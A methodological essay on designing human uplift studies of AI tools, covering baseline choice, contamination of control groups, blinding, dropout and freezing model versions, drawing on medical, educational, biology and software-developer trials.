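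The 33.6% unaided accuracy in the table is the average of two arms that started at different levels, about 36% for search and about 31% for AMIE. This explains why McDuff and colleagues also give 36.1% as the unaided accuracy in one comparison. The starting levels can be worked out by subtracting each arm's net gain from its final result. In the search arm, 37 lists gained the correct diagnosis and 12 lost it, a net gain of 25. In the AMIE arm, 73 gained it and 11 lost it, a net gain of 62.

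The AMIE arm started 5 points behind the search arm by chance. Its final accuracy was 7 points higher, but its improvement over its unaided score was 12 points larger (62 extra cases out of 302, against 25). Both are valid estimates of what AMIE added beyond search, and an analysis that adjusts for each arm's starting point would usually give an answer between them. Collecting an unaided score first makes this adjustment possible, even though it can't show how much the tools improve on no aid.

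The study came closer to comparing search with AMIE alone than to comparing search with AMIE and search together, because physicians in the AMIE arm used other resources in fewer than 5% of tasks, though they were allowed to. AMIE also had the text of each case loaded in advance. In ordinary practice, physicians would have to describe the patient themselves and might leave something out.

### People's usual resources as the comparison

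Leaving out important details was a serious problem in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios, then decide what kind of care they needed and name the conditions that might be responsible. They gave three groups one chatbot each (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and told the control group to use whatever they would normally use at home.

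This is a "usual resources" baseline, the equivalent of usual care in a medical trial. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, most often the National Health Service website. This baseline shows what would happen if people started using the chatbot instead of the resources they normally use, but the comparison depends on what those resources are. In a country without a well-known public health website, the same instruction could produce a much weaker control group.

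People using a chatbot chose the right kind of care in at most 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. They named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, that odds ratio would mean about 47% of the control group did.

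The models did much better alone. When given the full scenarios, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right care 56.3% of the time. In conversations with people, they mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the person's first message left out necessary information. Even when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, people did not always include it in their answers.

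Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with an LLM that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did, and their results on individual scenarios predicted little or nothing about which scenarios people would find hard. A researcher who simulates one of the arms to save money could therefore get both the baseline and the effect wrong.

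The design compares a chatbot with other resources, so in the previous section's notation it is closer to M − S than to differential uplift, B − S. A chatbot could lower scores when it replaces search and still raise them when people use it alongside search. One of the models, Command R+, looked up information on the internet before replying, but its users also did worse than the control group at naming conditions. Participants took part between August and October 2024, so newer models might do better. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether their users would benefit.

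### The same facts in a different form

People may do better or worse with a chatbot than with web search because the chatbot gives them different information or because it presents the information differently. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving both groups the same facts.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers judge factual claims with no aid, with passages from a search system or with an explanation written by an LLM. People relied too heavily on the explanation when it was wrong, a problem that an average over all the claims could hide. Si and colleagues concluded that explanations may not be a reliable replacement for reading the passages, especially when mistakes have serious consequences.

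Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments on learning, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, with 10,462 people in total. They randomly assigned people to research a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, with either Google or ChatGPT, as Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* describes. The participants then wrote advice for a friend. In some experiments, the chatbot and the search results contained an identical set of facts.

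Melumad and Yun propose that people who learn from an LLM's summary risk developing shallower knowledge than people who use web search, "even when the core facts in the results are the same" (abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). They attribute this to the summary sparing people the work of finding sources and putting them together. They measured depth both by asking participants how much they had learned and by analysing the advice participants gave. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 independent evaluators, who did not know where the advice came from, rated advice based on LLMs as less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web search.

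Adding links to the chatbot's answers did not remove the difference. Science News' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that only about a quarter of the roughly 800 people in that experiment clicked on a link. Having access to sources through a chatbot is therefore a different treatment from having to search for them. But the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, and people with more at stake might have clicked more often.

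Holding the facts constant lets the experiment isolate the effect of how a tool presents information. It also removes one of the main reasons to use a model, which is that it may find or combine information that a person would miss. Such a study can help a teacher decide how students should learn from a source, but it could greatly underestimate how much a model helps someone who can't find the source. *Changing the Optics* (2026) notes that some educational studies comparing search with generative AI use the open web, while others restrict both to course materials.

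### A human tutor as the alternative

Paskov and colleagues found that some uplift studies give the control group access to human experts. Comparing against this group shows whether a model can replace an expert whom people could ask for help. In an expert baseline, by contrast, the experts do the task themselves.

*How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025) describes the design of a study by Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan of how students respond to difficult work. Ennion randomly assigned 150 students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college to a human teacher, an AI tutor or the open internet. The AI tutor was a simplified version of Khanmigo, the tutoring chatbot of the educational non-profit Khan Academy. The students could attempt up to eight mathematics questions, which Ennion had made harder than they were likely to manage.

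The main outcomes were effort, perseverance, resilience and willingness to take on further challenges. Ennion measured these partly by how many questions students attempted and how difficult they wanted future questions to be. Downes (2026) writes in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, a commentary on the published results, that students reported an easier time with the human tutor. Ennion and McLellan concluded that an AI tutor may keep students engaged without providing everything a human tutor does.

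If the study had compared the AI tutor only with search, it could have shown whether students did better with the AI than working alone with search, but not whether a school would lose anything by using it instead of a teacher. A comparison with only the teacher might have made the AI seem a poor choice even for students who have nobody to ask. A school that can't afford individual tutoring therefore needs the comparison with search.

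### When the last release becomes the baseline

A developer who already offers a model may want to know only what the next one adds. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task with no aid, 25% with search, 40% with search and an old model, and 45% with search and a new model.

| Condition | Success rate | Gain over no aid | Gain over search | Gain over old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 10% | – | – | – |
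| Search | 25% | 15 points | – | – |
| Search and old model | 40% | 30 points | 15 points | – |
| Search and new model | 45% | 35 points | 20 points | 5 points |

The new model adds 5 points over the old one, while the gain from AI over search grows from 15 points to 20. If the developer accepts any release that adds less than 10 points over the previous model, it would accept this one. It would also accept five more releases that added 5 points each, without ever considering the total gain, even though 70% of people would then succeed, 45 points more than with search.

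One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem, because gradual changes in the baseline can hide a large change in what people can do. Paskov and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake of keeping an outdated baseline that no longer resembles the tools people have. If everyone already had the old model, a developer who still reported a 20-point gain over search would exaggerate the effect of the new release.

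The right number to use depends partly on whether anyone can withdraw the old model. If people have already downloaded an open-weight model, they will keep it whatever the developer decides, so the new release adds 5 points to the success rate. If the old model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer could withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards, and treating it as permanent ignores those options. Competition makes the problem harder because two companies can each justify a release by pointing to the other's latest model, and each can be right that its own release adds 5 points while success rates keep rising.

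Developers also have some freedom to pick a baseline that suits them. McCaslin and colleagues write that, in tests of general ability, companies have sometimes compared their models with competitors' outdated scores to make their own look better. In safety tests, developers have the opposite incentive, because a stronger comparison model makes the new one seem less dangerous. Stating the baseline before the study begins makes either choice easier to spot.

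Small steps are also hard to measure. With 100 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for a 5-point gain over the old model would run from about −9 to 19 points. A developer could find "no significant increase" after every release, even if each one added 5 points. The same number of people would be enough to show that AI made some difference compared with search, because the interval for that 20-point gain would run from about 7 to 33 points. Including both a search arm and an old-model arm lets a study estimate the gain from the new release and the total gain over search.

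### Search engines that contain AI answers

Web search has become hard to use as a fixed baseline because search engines now include generative AI. Google, for example, shows AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its ordinary links. If someone repeated the study by Bean and colleagues today and told the control group to search as usual, many of its members would get some help from a language model.

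People also switch between AI and web search. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied how LLM use interacts with search and browsing in everyday life. Their results are consistent with an association between LLMs and more exploration by individuals. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* tested conventional search and AI-assisted search both separately and together. According to the paper, students with both can use AI to clarify the problem or suggest keywords, then check the facts with a search engine.

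Researchers can therefore use either search without AI answers or current search, which includes them, as the baseline. Suppose the 25% success rate above came from search without AI answers, and 33% of people succeed when the search engine shows them. If 45% succeed when they also have the new chatbot, its uplift is 20 points over AI-free search but 12 points over current search. The 8-point difference is still a benefit of AI, but people already get it from the search page.

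Leaving AI answers out of the web search arm makes the control condition more consistent. A search company can change its AI answers at any time, and they may appear for one participant's query but not for another's, so a control group that sees them receives an uneven and changing dose of the treatment. Without them, a study from 2026 is easier to compare with one from 2024, although the web itself also changes and some of its pages now contain text that models wrote. If the same model writes both the search summaries and the chatbot's replies, the comparison also subtracts part of the model's own effect, and the chatbot would appear to provide less uplift the more its developer built the model into search.

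Those who prefer ordinary search, including its AI answers, as the baseline can reply that hardly anyone now has search without them. A company that buys a chatbot for its staff will not get the 20 points, because the staff already have AI answers in their search results. Removing those answers could also make the control group perform worse than it would have before AI answers existed, if people have come to rely on them.

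What counts as AI-free isn't obvious, either. Search engines have long used machine learning to rank results, and few people would want to remove that. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that some tools "used to be called AI" but no longer are, and that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant. A workable rule is to exclude anything that writes an answer or holds a conversation, and to allow tools that only find or rank what other people have written. The next section covers how to enforce such a rule.

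For a study of dangerous capabilities, AI-free search is the better main baseline. The purpose is usually to measure how much AI has changed what an attacker can do, and that change would look smaller each year if the baseline included every AI feature added to search. An additional arm with ordinary search, including its AI features, would show how much of the dangerous help is already available. For a study of whether to buy or recommend a tool, ordinary search should be the main baseline because the buyer would otherwise use it.

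If researchers can run only one search arm, they can use a short pilot to check how much it matters whether the search includes AI answers. They can enter typical queries for the task and record how often an AI answer appears and whether it contains anything useful. Search with and without AI answers may be almost the same for dangerous topics if the search engine shows no AI answers for them, but the two may differ a lot for everyday medical questions.

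The interviewees in Paskov and colleagues' study suggested standard sets of control tools for common settings, such as academic research or professional services, so that different teams would measure uplift against the same baseline. Until such standards exist, a report needs to name the search engine, the dates, which AI features were on, and the other websites and software that the control group could use.

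## Keeping the groups comparable

After choosing a baseline, researchers need groups that differ only in whether they have the model. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but they can become less comparable during the study. Control participants may secretly open a chatbot, graders may favour one group, and frustrated participants may quit.

Researchers rarely describe these problems in print, so Paskov and colleagues asked them directly. In July and August 2025 they contacted 53 experts, starting from published uplift studies and then following interviewees' suggestions. Sixteen agreed to interviews, which lasted 30 to 70 minutes, and two team members independently coded every transcript by theme. Of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed, six were about biology, and seven tested in some way whether a model could help an attacker. The researchers did not expect to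 publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons.

Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges from their interviews. They judged only one, the model changing during the study, to be specific to language models. They judged that four others have precedents in other trials but are hard to solve with the usual remedies: choosing the control condition, uneven skill with AI, AI use in the control group, and participants' expectations. They considered the rest familiar difficulties with measurement, recruitment, documentation and interpretation. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how developers run their own studies.

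### Recruiting participants

Researchers who study misuse can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and circumstances differ from an attacker's. They also have to decide what counts as a novice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do practical laboratory work. The researchers advertised at universities, on social media and at community events around Boston, and accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates and half were in biological fields. Many may already have known some biology, so the result may not hold for someone who has never taken a biology course.

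The label "novice" also needed care in the benchmark study by Zhang and colleagues. The ten participants they classed as having non-scientific backgrounds included a computer science student and a psychology student specialising in neuroscience. Some people in the study also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which may have helped them get more from the models than most novices would.

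An unusual group of participants limits how far the results generalize, but it does not bias the comparison between arms, because assignment spreads its members across both. Readers can spot such a group if the researchers publish a detailed enough table of participants' backgrounds.

If people learn their group before they agree to take part, those who wanted the chatbot can drop out when they don't get it, and the control group loses its keenest AI users. Hong and colleagues obtained consent before the study began and excluded anyone who refused random assignment. This protects the comparison, but the trial provides no information about people who would refuse.

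### Assigning people, tasks or whole groups

Randomization can still fail if someone running the study sees the next assignment in advance. A staff member who knows that the next place is in the AI arm might save it for a promising recruit, and the groups would then differ in background by more than chance would explain.

Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician randomly assign participants to groups. The statistician used public random numbers from the US standards agency NIST, drawn at times the researchers had registered beforehand, so outsiders could check that nobody had repeated the assignment until they liked the result. Study staff could not see the assignment list. The statistician separately randomized people who preferred morning sessions and people who preferred afternoon sessions. This was meant to ensure there was enough laboratory space, but it also kept time of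 day from being mixed up with the effect of AI.

Even proper random assignment leaves some differences between groups. In that trial, 12 of the 77 people in the AI arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 3 of the 76 controls. Chance could easily produce the overall difference in education levels between the two groups (p = 0.26), and their average scores for biology experience were close (5.0 and 4.4 out of 30). Anyone who compares dozens of characteristics will find a few that look uneven. Researchers can avoid arguing about them afterwards by choosing in advance which characteristics to adjust for.

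On the written tasks, Zhang and colleagues alternated the two conditions in a fixed order, which is easy to run but predictable. Someone who knew that their next task came with a chatbot could save a hard question for it, which would make the questions in the AI condition harder on average. Participants picked their tasks from a shared spreadsheet and were supposed to work on whichever test had the fewest completed tasks. This rule limited such choices, but drawing the condition at random after each person had committed to a task would have prevented them. Zhang and colleagues did use random assignment for the coding and other long tasks.

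Classmates and colleagues may also pass on a chatbot's suggestions to people in the control group, a problem researchers call spillover. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends randomising at the level where people influence one another, for example by assigning whole classes instead of individual students. This makes the estimate less precise, since students in the same class tend to have similar scores. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes, 300 students in ten classes provide about as much information as 77 students assigned individually.

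### Time, materials, pay and workspace

After assignment, both groups should receive the same treatment in everything except the model. Any other difference becomes part of the measured effect.

In the laboratory trial, both arms had 39 four-hour sessions, the same kinds of equipment and supplies, and laptops and phones provided by the researchers. Neither arm got technical help from staff. Everyone completed safety training and the same introduction to AI before random assignment, so the AI arm did not receive extra teaching. Anyone put off by the training would also leave before assignment, which keeps their departure from unbalancing the groups. However, people who have just learned to use a chatbot may find it harder to do without one.

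The two arms worked in separate rooms, which limited spillover between them. But slower equipment or more interruptions in one room would have made AI assistance look more or less helpful than it was. Researchers who separate the groups can log equipment faults in each room or swap the rooms halfway through.

Time limits can be hard to match across groups when participants control the timer. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the same limit for a task, but participants ran their own timers and paused them for breaks. A person in the AI condition who paused the timer while waiting for a long report from the model would have had extra time. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but a study can check by comparing the timer with the computer's record of when each person opened and submitted the task.

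Instructions can also bias a study. After each task, Zhang and colleagues suggested questions for participants to reflect on, including one for controls about which obstacles an LLM might have helped them overcome. On the written tasks, the same ten people worked in both conditions, so this question could have reminded them of what they were missing and made them try less hard without the LLM. Asking both groups the same neutral question, such as "What held you up?", would avoid this risk.

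Pay affects how hard people work and whether they cheat. A fixed fee rewards people for finishing early, which may be easier for the AI group. Hourly pay gives nobody a reason to finish early, so it can hide any time the model saves. A prize for success makes participants more like motivated professionals or attackers, but Paskov and colleagues point out that it also gives the control group a reason to break the rules.

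### Keeping AI out of the control arm

Contamination was among the main worries in those interviews. One researcher expected cheating to be a bigger problem than in drug trials, because anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot, while people in a drug trial's control group probably can't get the drug.

#### How secret use shrinks the result

Return to the earlier example, in which 25% of people succeed with search and 40% succeed with search and a model. Suppose 20% of the controls secretly use the model and benefit from it as much as anyone else. The control group's success rate becomes

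0.80 × 25% + 0.20 × 40% = 28%

The measured uplift is 40 − 28 = 12 points, although the true uplift is 15. A study designed to detect 15 points would need about 56% more participants to detect 12 equally well.

People in the AI arm who never use the model dilute the result in the same way. If everyone who uses it gains equally, then

measured uplift = true uplift × (share of the AI arm using it − share of controls using it)

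If 10% of the AI arm ignore the model and 20% of controls use it, the 15-point difference shrinks to 15 × (0.90 − 0.20) = 10.5 points. Whether to adjust for non-use depends on what the study is meant to measure. A company that wants to know the effect of offering staff a chatbot should include the people who don't use it, while a study of what the model can do for its users may need to adjust for them.

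Researchers who know how many people broke the rules can correct the estimate by dividing the measured 12 points by 0.80, which gives the true uplift of 15 points. This works only if the secret users gained as much as the people in the AI arm. Deleting the rule-breakers can make the estimate worse, because the people who remain are no longer a random sample. Suppose the 20 secret users among 100 controls were the most determined people in the group, and 10 of them would have succeeded with search alone, compared with 15 of the other 80. Without them, the control group's success rate is 15 out of 80, or 19%, and the measured uplift is 21 points, which overestimates the true 15.

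#### Two ways of enforcing the rule

The two biology studies both had a search arm without AI, but they enforced it very differently.

| | Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | Benchmark study (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers in search results | Firewalls blocked them | Researchers told participants to use the search engine's "Web" tab |
| Chatbot websites | Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked them | Researchers forbade their use |
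| Monitoring | Software that tracked activity, plus an exit survey | A log of all model use on the study's own platform |
| Pay | Hourly, with a bonus for completing the protocol | Hourly for most people on the written tasks, with no reward for performance |
| AI use by controls | 4 of 76 reported some | Unknown outside the platform |

Hong and colleagues also banned outside help from people. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging apps. These measures covered the study's own devices and network. Outside the sessions, the trial depended on a rule against studying the tasks at home.

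The exit survey gives some idea of whether people kept the rules. Of the 76 controls, 65 said they had never used an AI tool during the study, two said they had done so once, and two said they had in up to a quarter of sessions. Seven gave no answer, either because they declined the survey when they withdrew or because the researchers lost touch with them. Leaving out the four who admitted using AI did not change any of the trial's conclusions.

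Some people may have lied, but we can estimate a rough worst case from the survey. If the four and the seven had all used AI and got its full benefit, 11 of 76 controls (14%) would have broken the rule, and a true uplift of 15 points would have appeared as about 13. Contamination on that scale is too small to explain why the trial found no significant difference in its main outcome.

Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. The "Web" tab shows ordinary links without Google's AI Overview, but people have to remember to select it. The platform's log would show whether a control participant used the study's models, but not whether they opened ChatGPT in another browser window. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that cheating was unlikely because most participants on the written tasks were staff who worked in person and earned the same regardless of their score. This argument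 does not cover the coding and other long tasks, which different people completed.

The weaker enforcement casts little doubt on the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found on most tests, because contamination normally makes a benefit look smaller. If controls secretly used AI, the true gains were larger still. Contamination could matter more for the one test on which the two groups scored about the same. Zhang and colleagues attribute that result to having given everyone the key research paper, which is plausible, but contamination could also be part of the explanation. Researchers who expect a small effect, or want to show that there is none, therefore need the stricter method.

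A strict firewall stops only the AI tools its operators know about, and it may also block useful sites that have added a chatbot. People who normally ask a colleague or post a question online may do worse under the restrictions than they would in ordinary life. Before the study starts, researchers can try typical searches on the restricted computers to check whether any AI tools still work and which useful sites are blocked.

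#### Finding out what happened

The interviewees suggested several ways to prevent or detect leaks between groups. Researchers can monitor the controls, supply restricted laptops, or keep the groups apart by scheduling them at different times or recruiting people who don't know one another. They can also offer an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit without penalty that they used AI. An amnesty is more believable if everyone has already been paid. Several interviewees preferred giving people incentives to follow the rules over relying on catching those who don't.

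Contamination can also leave traces in participants' work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and more often contained step-by-step lists. One control answer in that style doesn't prove AI use, since some people write that way. But if controls' answers become longer and more list-like over several weeks while their scores rise, the researchers should suspect that some have started using a chatbot. Spillover is harder to detect, because a control who repeats a tip from a friend with AI access leaves no record of AI use. One sign is that controls who share a class or office with AI users do better than controls who don't.

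### Who knows which group someone is in

In a drug trial, the control group can take a placebo, an inactive pill that looks like the real one. This is called blinding, and it stops patients' hopes from affecting one group more than the other. Nothing similar exists for a chatbot, because people know whether they are talking to one.

Participants' expectations may therefore affect the result. Someone who believes that AI makes hard tasks possible might keep going for longer or stop checking their work. Someone in the control group might feel disadvantaged and give up. Hong and colleagues asked participants about effort and frustration throughout the trial and got similar answers from both arms, which is some evidence against widespread discouragement among controls. But between weeks 2 and 8, controls became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people who had it became less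 convinced that it was helping.

Researchers disagree about whether to treat these effects as a bias. Those who want to measure what the model itself contributes have reason to remove them. Otherwise, two studies of the same model could reach different results just because one team told participants it was a breakthrough and the other told them it was an experimental tool. Those who want to predict ordinary use can reply that real users also know they have AI, and that the confidence it gives them is part of its effect. Paskov and colleagues present this as a choice about how to interpret the result, which researchers can't settle with a statistical correction.

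The second view is stronger when a study informs a decision about releasing or buying a model, but only if participants expect roughly what real users would expect. Real users will not share any excitement that comes from the recruitment advert. Researchers can measure how much expectations matter by giving everyone in the AI arm the same model but describing it enthusiastically to half of them and neutrally to the rest. If 42% of the first half succeed and 38% of the second, the enthusiastic description adds about 4 points, which readers can take into account when judging the 15-point uplift.

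Expectations are a more serious problem when participants rate their own performance than when a machine or an independent grader measures it. Unlike participants, graders can be blind to which arm an answer came from. A grader who knows that an answer came from the AI arm may look for brilliance or for made-up facts, which will bias the scores.

Hong and colleagues gave participants secret codes for submitting their samples. Two coordinators, who took no part in the design, grading or analysis, collected the samples and mixed those from both arms into batches so that arrival time would not reveal which arm a sample came from. The lead investigators and statisticians did not know the assignments either. They were still blinded when they relaxed the success threshold for one task after the trial had ended, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one arm.

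Even after names are removed from written work, long answers and tidy lists can reveal a chatbot's involvement. Researchers can test the blinding by asking graders to guess which arm each answer came from. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed, and the scores deserve less confidence.

### People who leave

Randomly assigned groups can stop being comparable when people quit. Suppose 20 of the 100 controls in the worked example quit in frustration, and all of them would have failed. If the researchers analyse only those who stayed, 25 of 80 controls succeeded (31%), and the model's measured uplift falls from 15 points to 9. Counting the 20 as failures restores the correct figure of 15.

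Counting dropouts as failures is reasonable when the outcome is finishing the task, since someone who gives up has not finished it. It is less convincing when people leave because they are ill or have moved away. Suppose each arm starts with 100 people and loses 16 for unknown reasons, and 25 of the remaining controls and 40 of the remaining AI users succeed. If all 16 missing controls would have succeeded and none of the missing AI users would have, the true uplift is −1 percentage point. If the reverse is true, it is 31 points. Neither extreme is likely, but the groups may no longer be comparable even when equal numbers drop out.

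In the laboratory trial, 64 of 76 controls and 64 of 77 people in the AI arm met the attendance requirement, which for most was at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The main analysis included all 153 people and counted those who fell short as not having completed the tasks. Hong and colleagues also analysed the 128 regular attenders separately, after a committee that did not know who was in which arm had decided who qualified. On one task, the benefit of AI was statistically significant only in this smaller group. The main analysis is safer to rely on because it compares the full groups as they were randomly assigned.

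A table of dropouts should give the number, timing and reasons for each arm. For example, two people in the AI arm left within 48 hours without using the models, so using the tools can't be why they left. If controls mostly leave after the hardest task while AI users leave at random times, the dropouts are probably related to the treatment.

### Developers who would not work without AI

People can also distort a study before assignment, by refusing to take part or holding back some of their work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to repeat a well-known trial.

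In the original 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues used a within-person design. They randomly allowed or banned AI for each task that 16 experienced open-source developers worked on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*), so a study that relied on their opinions would have reported a benefit.

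METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and the latest tools. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers who had taken part in the first trial, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero. (METR reports these results as speedups of −18% and −4%, where the minus sign means less time.)

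METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls these new figures an unreliable signal of AI's current effect. Developers had come to depend on AI so much that they did not want to risk being told to work without it, so some developers and some tasks never entered the experiment. METR thinks AI's benefit may be much larger for those developers and tasks.

Random assignment can't fix this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four, so the average saving is 26%. The developer doesn't want to do those four without AI and leaves them out of the study. Even if the researchers randomise the remaining six carefully, they will find a saving of 10%. The usual dropout table won't show the problem, because the developer left the four tasks out before the researchers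 began counting.

Researchers could detect the problem by asking developers to list all their upcoming work before explaining that AI might be off limits for some of it, then comparing the tasks they submit with those they hold back. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what participants said. But in a passage quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026), it describes its data as "only very weak evidence" of how much more they gained. METR is now changing the study's design and looking for other ways to measure the effect.

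One alternative from the interviews by Paskov and colleagues is to study a new tool's gradual release. Companies often can't give a product to everyone at once, so some staff or regions get it first. If the order depends on server capacity or geography rather than on who would benefit most, the people still waiting can serve as controls without giving up anything they already have. But in 2026, many of those waiting will already use other AI tools, so the baseline would no longer be work without AI.

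## Fixing the AI system that participants use

Participants in the AI arm use a product that combines a model's weights with hidden instructions from the developer, usage limits, safety filters, an app or web page, and tools such as web search. A change to any of these can change how much people benefit, so all of them are part of the treatment. In a frozen version of the product, they all stay the same throughout the study.

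One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had begun designing an experiment when the public models could run code and install software tools. One of those models later began refusing many more requests, though its name stayed the same, and the researcher could no longer get the earlier version.

The software around a model can affect results even when the model stays the same. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), which tested how models choose between fixed options, found that one effect depended on the version of the client, the program that passes requests to the model. It therefore reports each measurement of that effect with a client version, a model version and a date. Usage limits are also part of the treatment participants receive. Zhang and colleagues let participants make one request an hour to Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports.

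### What to record and freeze

| Part of the system | What can change | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider puts a new model behind an old name | Use a dated version and log it with every reply |
| System instructions | The developer rewrites them without notice | Write your own and save the full text |
| Tools | Web search, code or image features appear or disappear | List what is switched on, and block additions |
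| Usage limits | The provider slows or cuts off heavy users | Buy the same plan for everyone and log each cut-off |
| Safety filters | The model starts refusing more or fewer requests | Record the settings and count refusals |
| Interface | The app changes, or starts remembering past chats | Fix the app version, switch memory off and use new accounts |

Software can usually call a model by an alias, which the provider can point at a newer model, or by the name of a snapshot, which should not change. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in programs that use language models, gives "gpt-4o" as an example of an alias and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" as an example of a snapshot. Researchers who use an alias may get new weights, prompts and filters without being told.

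Dated model names are mostly available through an API, the channel by which other software sends requests to a model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) points out that some popular chatbots show no version. Researchers can instead build their own chat page on top of the API. Zhang and colleagues gave participants such a tool, connected to several companies' models. The researchers then control the instructions and keep the logs, but their page may lack features that people use in the commercial app.

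A dated model name doesn't guarantee that the model will remain available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested eight model variants, and the provider withdrew four of them a month later. An eight-week trial could lose its model halfway through. Researchers should ask the provider for a written commitment to keep the model available throughout the study. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes that providers let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and offer some assurance that they have done so. Paskov and colleagues suggest secure research environments for snapshots too sensitive to release publicly.

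Open-weight models avoid the problem because researchers can keep their own copy. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends including at least one open model in every study, so that others can repeat part of the work after a commercial model is no longer available. This takes little extra work when a computer runs the whole test, but an uplift study would have to recruit participants for another arm. For closed models, the paper recommends reporting the API version, the access date and the settings that control how the model picks its words, and archiving prompt templates and sample conversations.

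#### Checking for silent changes

Logs record what participants received, but their questions differ from week to week, so a change in the answers may come from the questions rather than the AI system. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by sending a fixed set of test prompts every week through the same interface that participants use. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) used this method over 18 months, giving GPT models identical prediction tasks to measure how much their performance drifted.

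Suppose the set has 200 prompts and the model refuses 10 of them in the first week and 24 in the fourth. An increase this large would rarely happen by chance (p ≈ 0.01). Sending the set again the next day would show whether the increase lasts.

Prompts used to check whether the AI system has changed need to be hard or borderline. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked four models to judge scientific and pseudo-scientific statements in late October and again in November 2025, and documented the effect of an unannounced update to Grok, xAI's chatbot, between the two rounds. Every model judged the plainly true and plainly false statements correctly in both rounds, so a test set made only of those would have missed the update.

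### When the model changes during the study

Some updates reach everyone in the AI arm at once. If both arms work over the same weeks, the comparison with search is still fair, but the measured effect is an average across versions. For example, if half the study runs on a version that adds 10 points and half on one that adds 20, the measured effect will be about 15 points.

In a hypothetical study, a better version of the AI system replaces the old one after the first month, and each participant attempts the task once, soon after joining. The comparison between arms becomes unreliable if they enroll participants at different rates.

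| | Search arm | AI arm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month, old version | 14 of 70 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 10 points |
| Second month, new version | 9 of 30 (30%) | 35 of 70 (50%) | 20 points |
| Both months together | 23 of 100 (23%) | 44 of 100 (44%) | 21 points |

The overall gain of 21 points is larger than the gain in either month. People who joined later did better even without AI, perhaps because the staff had learned to explain the task more clearly. Most of the AI arm joined later, so the 21 points include some of the difference between early and late recruits.

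Comparing people only with others from the same month, then averaging the two monthly gains, corrects the estimate. Each month had 100 participants, so the two gains count equally and average 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 29. If 50 people had joined each arm in each month, the pooled rates would have been 25% and 40%, which also differ by 15 points.

The 10-point difference between the two months has an interval from −18 to 38, and the people who took part in each month were not the same, so these results don't show that the new version doubled the uplift.

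This fix works only if both arms have participants in every period. Researchers can ensure this by randomising in small blocks, for example by assigning two of every four new participants to each arm. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends block randomisation for studies with fewer than 500 people.

An update that reaches only part of the AI arm is harder to deal with. Companies may release a new version to some customers first, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations also behaves differently for each user. Paskov and colleagues treat this as a threat to internal validity, because people in the same arm no longer get the same treatment. Comparing calendar periods doesn't help when both versions are in use on the same day. Comparing people who had the new version with people who didn't can also mislead, for example if the company upgraded its heaviest users first. Giving participants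 identical accounts reduces the risk, and logging the version behind each reply lets researchers see who used which version.

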